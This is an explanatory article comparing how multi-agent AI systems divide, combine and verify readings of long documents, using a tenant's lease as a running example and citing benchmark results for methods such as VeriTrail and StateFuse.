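Two workers might score the same evidence differently, so a calibration step gives them all a worked example. In it, a text states that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that he can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

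Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure, using Llama 3 70B on texts averaging over 100,000 tokens.

| Version | Retrieving facts | Understanding English texts | Debugging code | Finding a number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without calibration | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| Without calibration or the structured report | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

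On English texts, calibration accounts for about 2 points and the structured report for about 13. The test doesn't separate the extracted facts from the reasoning, so either could be responsible for most of the gain. In Xu and colleagues' framework, a fuller report reduces the link loss because it can give the lead facts that don't answer the question by themselves.

This work also directly compares dividing a text with reading it whole. Qwen2 72B averaged 54.7 over nine tasks when it read each text whole, and 66.0 when it followed the procedure. But about 70% of that gain came from one task, looking up a value in a long list of random pairs, where the score rose from 29.0 to 98.8. Current models rarely need help with such lookups. Scores on the two question-answering tasks rose by only 1 to 2 points.

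More surprisingly, Qwen2's score on the dialogue task doubled from 23.0 to 46.5. Links between parts should make such questions hard to divide, as Xu and colleagues found with their own questions. Better reports may have preserved some of those links. But Llama 3 70B scored only 17.5 with the same procedure, so the format alone wasn't enough.

### Letting agents follow the evidence

In *LongAgent*, the lead chooses which parts to have reread. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tree of Agents*, let the agents themselves decide what to reread:

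1. Five agents each read one part and write down their evidence and an answer.
2. Each agent reads the others' evidence and answers, then chooses which other parts to open. The prompt tells it to focus on the few agents that found relevant evidence if most found none.
3. It reads the chosen parts in every possible order and abandons an order when the next part adds nothing useful. It then answers from the longest sequence it completed.
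4. The agents vote, ignoring any that still have no answer. Another agent breaks ties.

In one published run, five agents answered a question about how three murder victims were connected. Three agents first gave answer C, one gave D, and only agent 4 gave A, that the victims had worked together. A vote at that point would have chosen C. The other four then asked to read agent 4's part of the document, agent 4 read another agent's part, and all five ended with A. The four that changed their answers had first read the text on which agent 4 based its answer, though their agreement doesn't prove that A was right.

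With Llama 3.1 8B, this procedure answered 54.3% of multiple-choice questions about detective novels correctly, compared with 33.0% for voting straight after separate reading. With DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 57.3% and 46.7%. Each test had 100 questions. Yu and colleagues didn't test the procedure without the instruction to focus on the few, so the gain could come from sharing evidence, reading more parts or changing the order. The procedure also used between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many tokens as *Chain of Agents*.

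With Llama on the detective novels, Yu and colleagues' agents answered 54.3% of the questions correctly and left 1.7% unanswered, so they got 44.0% wrong. *LongAgent* answered fewer correctly (48.7%) but left 15.7% unanswered, so it got only 35.6% wrong. Yu and colleagues also present their low share of unanswered questions as a sign that the agents avoid confident mistakes, but these figures point to the opposite conclusion. A tenant about to give notice may be better off with *LongAgent*, which gives fewer wrong answers.

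### Keeping both claims

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a shared memory for agents that stores conflicting claims side by side, whereas the methods discussed so far try to reach one answer. If one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the memory keeps both, with their sources, and marks the deadline as disputed. An agent may then choose one date or decline to choose, but choosing one doesn't delete the other. To correct a mistake, an agent adds a retraction, which can also cover copies of the same claim that arrive later.

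The memory needs rules for what counts as a conflict, because a deadline can have only one value but a list of tenants can have several. It also needs a way to match entries that describe the same thing in different words, which leads often failed to do with planted conflicts from separate workers.

On 282 questions with conflicting facts, Volkov and colleagues found that StateFuse was no more accurate than a plain list of all values or a memory that overwrote old values. All three reached 97.5%, mainly because the latest fact was usually the right one. Only StateFuse and the plain list showed the conflict, and they did so every time.

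When the software declined to choose between closely matched claims, accuracy fell to 64.9%, but wrong answers fell only from 2.5% to 2.1%. It lost about 92 right answers to avoid one wrong one. So reporting all conflicts to the user can do more harm than good when a simple rule, such as taking the latest entry, would resolve them.

Keeping both claims was more useful when agents could check them. In 50 constructed tasks, with the same number of checks for every method, agents that kept conflicting claims and declined to guess succeeded every time after checking. Agents with a memory that overwrote one claim with another succeeded in 60% of tasks and acted on a wrong value in the rest. Simpler memories that kept both values did as well as StateFuse, so the benefit comes from keeping and checking both values rather than from StateFuse's particular design.

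### Is it a misreading or a contradiction in the lease?

When one worker reports a fee of two months' rent and another reports three, the lead needs to see the sentence each worker based its figure on and where it appears in the lease.

The lead can discard a reply if its quotation isn't in the lease or is about something else, such as "three months' notice" that a worker mistook for a fee. If both quotations are genuine, they may apply to different situations. Clause 7.3 might set the fee for leaving after the first year and the schedule the fee for leaving during it, in which case the answer needs both figures with their conditions. The lease may also contain a rule for conflicts, such as a clause that gives the main terms priority over the schedules, or a later amendment that replaces one of the figures.

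If none of this explains the difference, the lease contradicts itself. Choosing one figure would require information the lease doesn't contain, such as what the parties intended or how a court would treat the conflict. The lead should report both: "Clause 7.3 sets the fee at two months' rent, the schedule sets it at three, and the lease doesn't specify which applies." The tenant can then ask the landlord before she gives notice. An answer of two months' rent would match clause 7.3 but could leave her a month's rent short.

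A vote can't settle this kind of contradiction. If the parts overlapped so that three workers read clause 7.3 and one read the schedule, two months would win three votes to one only because of where the software cut the lease.

### Which method would settle the tenant's question?

The table shows how each method would probably handle three problems from the lease example: worker B's claim that section 7 has no term about leaving early, the two fees, and the later start date in Schedule 3, which the worker reading that schedule left out.

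| Method | Worker B's claim | Two fees | Unreported start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | A tie with worker A | A tie, or one fee | Missed |
| LLM×MapReduce | Settled if B returns "NO INFORMATION" | Both reach the lead, with equal confidence | Probably missed |
| Tree of Agents | Settled if B opens A's part | Agents may read both, then vote for one | Missed unless an agent opens Schedule 3 |
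| StateFuse | Both claims kept until an agent checks | Both kept and shown | Missed |
| One agent with the whole lease | No split to cause it | Both available, but it may not notice | Both dates available, but it may not notice |

For the tenant's original question, the LLM×MapReduce report is probably enough. Worker A would return clause 7.3 as evidence, including the notice period and the one-year condition, and B would return "NO INFORMATION", so the lead would have no conflict to reconcile. If B instead wrote "section 7 has no such term" and gave it 5 points, the lead would have to recognise that a quoted clause outweighs a failure to find one, and the calibration example doesn't cover claims that a term is missing.

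The two fees would also need something like StateFuse. Each figure is in the lease, so both workers would deserve full confidence, and confidence scores couldn't be used to choose between them. A lead agent with both quotations could report the contradiction, but only if its instructions allow an answer with two figures.

None of the ways of combining replies would reliably catch the start-date problem. The simplest way to ensure that one agent sees both dates is to give it the whole lease, but it may still not connect them. In the planted-conflict test, single agents flagged only about a third of the conflicts for which they had read both figures. It would probably help to have the agent list every start date and fee, with clause numbers, before it answers, since the conflicting entries would then be next to each other.

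## What can a verification step catch?

Even after listing every fee and start date, a lead agent can copy one wrongly or add a condition that isn't in the lease, so many systems check the answer before the tenant receives it. A checker can compare the answer with the lease, with other agents' replies, or with what the same agent writes when asked again, and each comparison catches different failures.

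| Failure | Compared with the lease | Compared with other agents' replies | Compared with the same agent's repeated answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented detail | Caught if the checker reads the right passages | Caught if other agents disagree | Caught if the invention changes each time |
| Omission at a handoff | Missed, unless the checker looks for what the reply left out | Caught if another agent reported the detail | Mostly missed |
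| False absence claim | Caught if the checker searches everything the claim covers | Caught if another agent reports the clause | Missed if the agent never received the clause |
| Unresolved contradiction | Caught if the checker has both passages together | Caught if both figures reach the checker | Caught only if the agent has both passages and wavers |

Omissions are hard to catch because most checkers start from the answer and look for support in the document. Clause 7.3 supports Worker A's report that the tenant can leave early for two months' rent, but the report leaves out the notice period. To find that omission, a checker has to start from the clause and look for each of its conditions in the reply.

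Comparing agents' replies takes little extra work, since the replies already exist, but copies of one model make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how repeated exposure to unsupported claims can leave a whole group overconfident.

### Tracing a claim back to the document

VeriTrail, the method that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, compares an answer with its source when several models have written texts in between. It runs on a finished answer, so it can't stop an error from spreading the way a handoff check can. It works as follows:

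1. Software records every text in the process as a point in a graph: the parts of the document, each intermediate summary and the final answer. Arrows run from each text to the texts that a model wrote from it.
2. A model splits the final answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, VeriTrail starts with the texts that the final answer was written from. Software numbers their sentences, and a model returns the numbers of those that strongly imply that the claim, or some piece of it, is true or false. Software discards any number that doesn't exist and looks up the rest, so the model can pick an irrelevant sentence but can't make one up.
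4. A model judges the claim "fully supported", "not fully supported" or "inconclusive" on this evidence.
5. VeriTrail moves one step back towards the document. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, it follows only the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it goes back from every text it has just examined, in case it overlooked something.
6. It stops when it has reached the document, or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

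Suppose the lease team has an extra agent that merges the workers' summaries before the lead writes the answer. The answer says the tenant may leave early if the landlord agrees.

| Round | Text examined | Most relevant sentence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Merged summary | With the landlord's agreement, the tenant may leave early for two months' rent. | Fully supported |
| 2 | Workers' summaries | The tenant may leave early for a fee of two months' rent. | Not fully supported |
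| 3 | The lease | Clause 7.3, which doesn't mention the landlord's agreement | Not fully supported |

The merged summary supports the claim but the summaries it was made from don't, so the merging step probably introduced the landlord's agreement. The original example had no merging step. The lead wrote directly from two replies that didn't mention the landlord's agreement, so the first verdict would be negative and VeriTrail would place the error in the final answer.

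### How many unsupported claims does it find?

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on the book summaries described earlier and on answers to 20 questions about the news articles. They produced the answers with GraphRAG, a Microsoft method in which models extract people, organisations and relationships from the articles, write reports on groups of them, and draft answers from the reports. The main results use an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

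VeriTrail can stop at the first "not fully supported" verdict or require three in a row. The table compares both settings with simpler checks, in which a model judged each claim using 15 retrieved passages or the whole text.

| Method | Books: unsupported claims found | Books: flags that were right | News: unsupported claims found | News: flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VeriTrail, one negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
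| VeriTrail, three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o with 15 retrieved passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole text | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole text | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% |

(The news articles didn't fit in GPT-4.1 Mini's context window, so it usually received about 80% of them.)

The published rates imply that the book summaries contained about 96 unsupported claims among roughly 700. The stricter setting flagged about 188 claims, of which 83 were unsupported. Requiring three negative verdicts reduced the flags to about 90, of which 68 were correct. The stricter setting therefore found 15 more errors than the three-verdict rule but also raised 83 more false alarms. In the news answers, it found 43 more errors and raised about 80 more false alarms.

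If a lead deleted every flagged claim, the stricter setting would remove more sound statements than unsupported ones from the book summaries. I would therefore use that setting only where a person or another agent rereads the flagged claims, and require three verdicts where software deletes them automatically.

The comparison with whole-text reading is probably the most out of date. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini are old models, and current ones are much better at finding facts in long texts, so a single call with the whole lease might now do far better than in those rows. Metropolitansky and Larson also ran VeriTrail with DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large, which aren't recent either. It beat checking against retrieved passages on both main measures with each model, except on one measure with Mistral.

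The right answers behind these percentages are also uncertain. Five people labelled the news claims, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 for claims that nobody reported being unsure about.

### What does it cost?

With GPT-4o, the stricter setting cost $0.90 per claim for books and $1.22 for news. Requiring three negative verdicts raised these costs to $1.20 and $2.12, while human checking cost $1.65 and $2.41. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stricter setting cost $0.09 and $0.14.

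The news answers averaged 28 claims each, so checking one whole answer would cost about $34 with GPT-4o and $4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tenant's answer has only two or three claims, but she may not want to wait while a system checks every sentence of a longer one. The system could check only the statements she might act on, such as dates, fees and rights.

VeriTrail saves money by examining only some of the texts behind an answer. Each news answer came with a graph of about 114,000 texts, and the stricter setting examined 0.3% of them on average. For the books, it examined 38% of the texts.

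### Mistakes the checker makes

Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 60 of VeriTrail's errors from each collection. When the model accepted an unsupported claim, it had usually drawn an invalid inference or ignored part of the claim. For example, it accepted a claim that a character was eager to reunite with her husband, Harry. The book showed that she was eager to reunite with Harry, and the model inferred from this that they were married. It also accepted a claim that NATO and its member states had supplied weapons to Ukraine, although the articles supported this only for the member states. The model's reasoning included this distinction, but the model still accepted the whole claim.

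False alarms had more varied causes. In one, the model found the right sentence about a fall in Nike's clothing sales but left out the heading "North America" from several lines above. It then rejected the claim because the sentence didn't name the region. Similarly, if a schedule in a lease is headed "Commercial tenants only", a checker that selects a single sentence from it may apply a commercial fee to a flat.

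Other false alarms occurred when the support for a claim was scattered across a whole novel, as with a claim that three women's stories were interconnected. Giving the model more text per request might help. Results were best with 160 sentences at a time for books and 40 for news, and were worse for both at 320.

### Which step went wrong?

VeriTrail also traced errors in the news answers to particular stages of the process. About 41% of the unsupported claims it correctly identified seemed to come from the reports on groups of people and organisations, and 22% from the final answer. Different versions of the method ranked the stages fairly similarly, with an average correlation of about 0.66. But Metropolitansky and Larson didn't check where the errors arose against human judgements, so all the versions could be making the same mistake.

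Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AgentHallu*, though for general tasks such as mathematics, science and tool use. They collected 693 records of agents at work, averaging 7.6 steps, of which 443 ended in a wrong answer. People marked the responsible step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. Thirteen models then received each question and its full record, and had to decide whether the answer was wrong and, if so, where the error began.

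Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the responsible step in 41.1% of the wrong runs, while random guessing found it in 8.7%. GPT-5 found it in 32.7% this way. When GPT-5 received the record one step at a time and stopped at the first error, it reached 42.7% but used about 3.4 times as many tokens. Errors in using tools were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models located 11.6% of them on average, and the best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, located 19.4%.

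Even deciding whether a run had gone wrong was difficult. GPT-5 judged this correctly 70.6% of the time, and answering "wrong" for every run would have been correct 64% of the time.

These scores are low partly because the test leaves out most of the easy cases. Liu and colleagues had four models judge each record beforehand and dropped every case on which all four agreed. Three of those four were among the models they tested most closely. The human annotators, who had the correct answers, initially agreed on which step was responsible 77.9% of the time. Newer models would presumably score higher.

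The models in *AgentHallu* had to find the error by reading a long record, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more. A lease team can make the checker's job easier if software saves each worker's part of the lease and its reply, because the checker can then take one claim and compare it with one text at a time.

### Asking the same agent again

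A checker without access to the document can still test whether an agent gives the same answer twice. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a system called HASSUM that does this. Each time a worker agent replies, the system generates four more answers to the same prompt and calculates two scores.

One score, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

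H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and 1.61 (using natural logarithms) when five answers all differ in meaning. The other score, semantic density, uses a list of numbers to represent each answer's meaning, and is high when these lists are close together. The lead accepts a reply if entropy is at most 1.1 and density is at least 0.8. Otherwise it usually rewords the question, tries another worker or consults several.

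Knowlton and colleagues mostly used small workers, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and from 19% to 41% on questions that invite common misconceptions. But it fell from 55% to 45% and from 68% to 54% on two other sets of questions that combine several facts. In those two sets, the extra rounds mostly repeated the same wrong reasoning and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. The questions in those sets look more like the tenant's than the questions where accuracy rose do. Most settings had only one run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

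Using either score alone gave worse results than using neither. Cognizant's *Building More Reliable Multi-Agent Systems with Semantic Uncertainty* (2026), a summary by one of the labs involved, reports 66% on the yes-or-no questions with density alone, 64% with entropy alone, and 70% with neither.

The entropy test can also miss contradictions in answers about a lease. If a worker's answers fall into only two groups, their entropy can't exceed 0.69, which is too low to fail the test. A worker that answers "two months' rent" three times and "three months' rent" twice would therefore pass. It might also pass the density test, because the two answers are nearly identical in wording and topic. Knowlton and colleagues warn that density can miss contradictions between similar answers.

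### Why consistent errors escape

Asking an agent the same question repeatedly measures how much its answers vary, so it misses errors the agent makes every time. Worker B never received clause 7.3. If it is asked five times whether section 7 has a term about leaving early, it will probably answer no each time, because it is relying on the same incomplete text. The entropy would then be zero even though the answer is wrong.

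Knowlton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about who founded the University of Pittsburgh. With only the entropy score switched on, a worker wrongly named Andrew Mellon, and the system accepted the reply with a score of 1.01. The paper calls this a stable, consistent error. But a score above 0.69 requires at least three different meanings among the answers, so the samples must have varied, perhaps in other details of Mellon's life. With only density switched on, the system rejected the first reply at 0.65, asked again, and accepted the same wrong founder at 0.80.

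The paper's test with a stronger model is better evidence. When GPT-5.4 served as both worker and lead, its answers hardly varied, with an average entropy of 0.058. At that average, at most about 5% of replies could have exceeded the 1.1 threshold. Yet the system got 22% or 25% of questions wrong (the paper gives both figures), so entropy probably missed most of the errors. As models become more consistent, this kind of check is likely to flag fewer of their mistakes.

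Getting four extra answers from each of 43 workers also adds 172 generations per question, not counting anything the lead asks again. That effort would be better used to reread the lease.

### Why absence claims need their own check

VeriTrail checks a claim by looking for sentences that support it. This works for "clause 7.3 sets a fee" but not for "the lease says nothing about pets", because a lease that never mentions pets has no sentence to cite as support. VeriTrail would therefore mark this true claim "not fully supported". It should give the same verdict to the false claim that section 7 has no term about leaving early, because clause 7.3 contradicts it, so the verdict doesn't distinguish true claims of absence from false ones.

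Some absence claims may never be checked. Metropolitansky and Larson's *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduced the claim splitter that VeriTrail uses. Under the paper's guidelines for human annotators, "The search results did not find any indication of X" contains no verifiable claim. If the software follows the same rule, it would skip a worker's "I found no such term in my part" but might check the stronger claim "the lease has no such term". VeriTrail's instructions for reaching a verdict also tell the model to ignore sentences about missing information.

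*LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia entries written by models, uses a third verdict, "insufficient", for claims that the evidence doesn't address. The paper reports that without an explicit rule, a model judge confuses "not mentioned" with "refuted" and counts too many claims as false. The rule makes sense when the judge has only a few excerpts. But the claim "the lease doesn't mention pets" would be "insufficient" even if the judge had read every page and found no mention of them.

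Silence should count once the search has covered everything in question. A check for absence claims could therefore run like this:

1. Write down the claim with its scope, and turn it round. "Section 7 has no term about leaving early" becomes "some clause in section 7 lets the tenant leave early".
2. Have software list every clause within the scope, using the original lease and not the workers' parts. Add any definitions, schedules or amendments that could change those clauses.
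3. Go through the list looking for a counterexample. For each clause, a model returns either the exact words that let the tenant leave early or "none". A keyword search for "terminate", "surrender", "break" and similar words runs alongside it.
4. If the search finds a genuine counterexample, reject the claim and give the lead the clause.
5. If it finds none, record which clauses the model read, which words the software searched for and which pages failed to load. The lead may say that section 7 has no such term only if the record has no gaps. Otherwise it should say which clauses the team checked.

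Software should keep this record, because models often misjudge coverage. When Min and colleagues had models state coverage in a fixed format, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave as many unjustified "no" answers as when it was only given the coverage rule, and Gemma's rate of such answers rose from 44.6% to 55.6%. Some examples showed a partial list and mentioned a complete list that wasn't included. On those examples, adding step-by-step reasoning to the format lowered Haiku's accuracy by 37 percentage points and Qwen's by 30, but raised Gemma's by 20. A lease excerpt that mentions "the full agreement held by the landlord" could mislead a checker in the same way.

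A program can check on its own whether an exact phrase appears in a document. Min and colleagues standardised the text of their real documents, then used a program to confirm that each target phrase was missing. But a right to leave early can take many forms, so a person or a model has to read the clauses.

Under this reading, claims that something is absent take more work to check. VeriTrail could check a claim about the news by examining a few hundred texts, but to show that none of the articles mentions something, it would have to search all 3,199 passages they were split into. The extra work is trivial for a claim about section 7 of a lease.

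A verdict of "not supported" is also an absence claim, since it means no sentence in the document supports the statement. VeriTrail's stricter setting can reach that verdict from the intermediate summaries without reading the document, which probably explains some of its false alarms. A checker should therefore keep the same record for its own verdicts.

### Checking the tenant's answer

Claims that something is present take less work to check, because a worker can quote the words it relies on. A program standardises line breaks, spaces and quotation marks in both texts, looks for the quotation in the lease, and returns the clause number. This takes very little computation and catches any quotation that a worker has made up or altered. It can also reject a genuine quotation if scanning has garbled the lease, so a failed match should lead to another look at the page.

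An exact match proves only that the words are in the lease. Worker A could quote "the tenant may end this lease" and leave out "after the first year". The quote would also match a clause that began "Nothing in this section means that". So the program should return the whole clause for a model or person to compare with the claim.

| Statement | Check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker A: the tenant can leave early for two months' rent | Match the quotation, then read all of clause 7.3 | Supported, but the notice period and the one-year condition are missing |
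| Worker B: section 7 has no term about leaving early | Search every clause of section 7 for a counterexample | False, because of clause 7.3 |
| Lead: the landlord may agree to it | Search the whole lease for a sentence about the landlord's agreement | No support found, so the lead removes it |

Quotation matching wouldn't catch the wrong start date, because 1 March does appear on the first page. A model that read the whole page would miss the error too, because the correct, later date is in Schedule 3.

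But an answer that relies on 1 March also assumes that nothing else in the lease changes the start date. The checker can test this absence claim by searching the whole lease for any other start date, which should turn up 1 June. The same search for another early-termination fee should turn up the three months' rent in the schedule. The checker can ask about the few figures the tenant will act on in a single request, which takes one more full reading of the lease.
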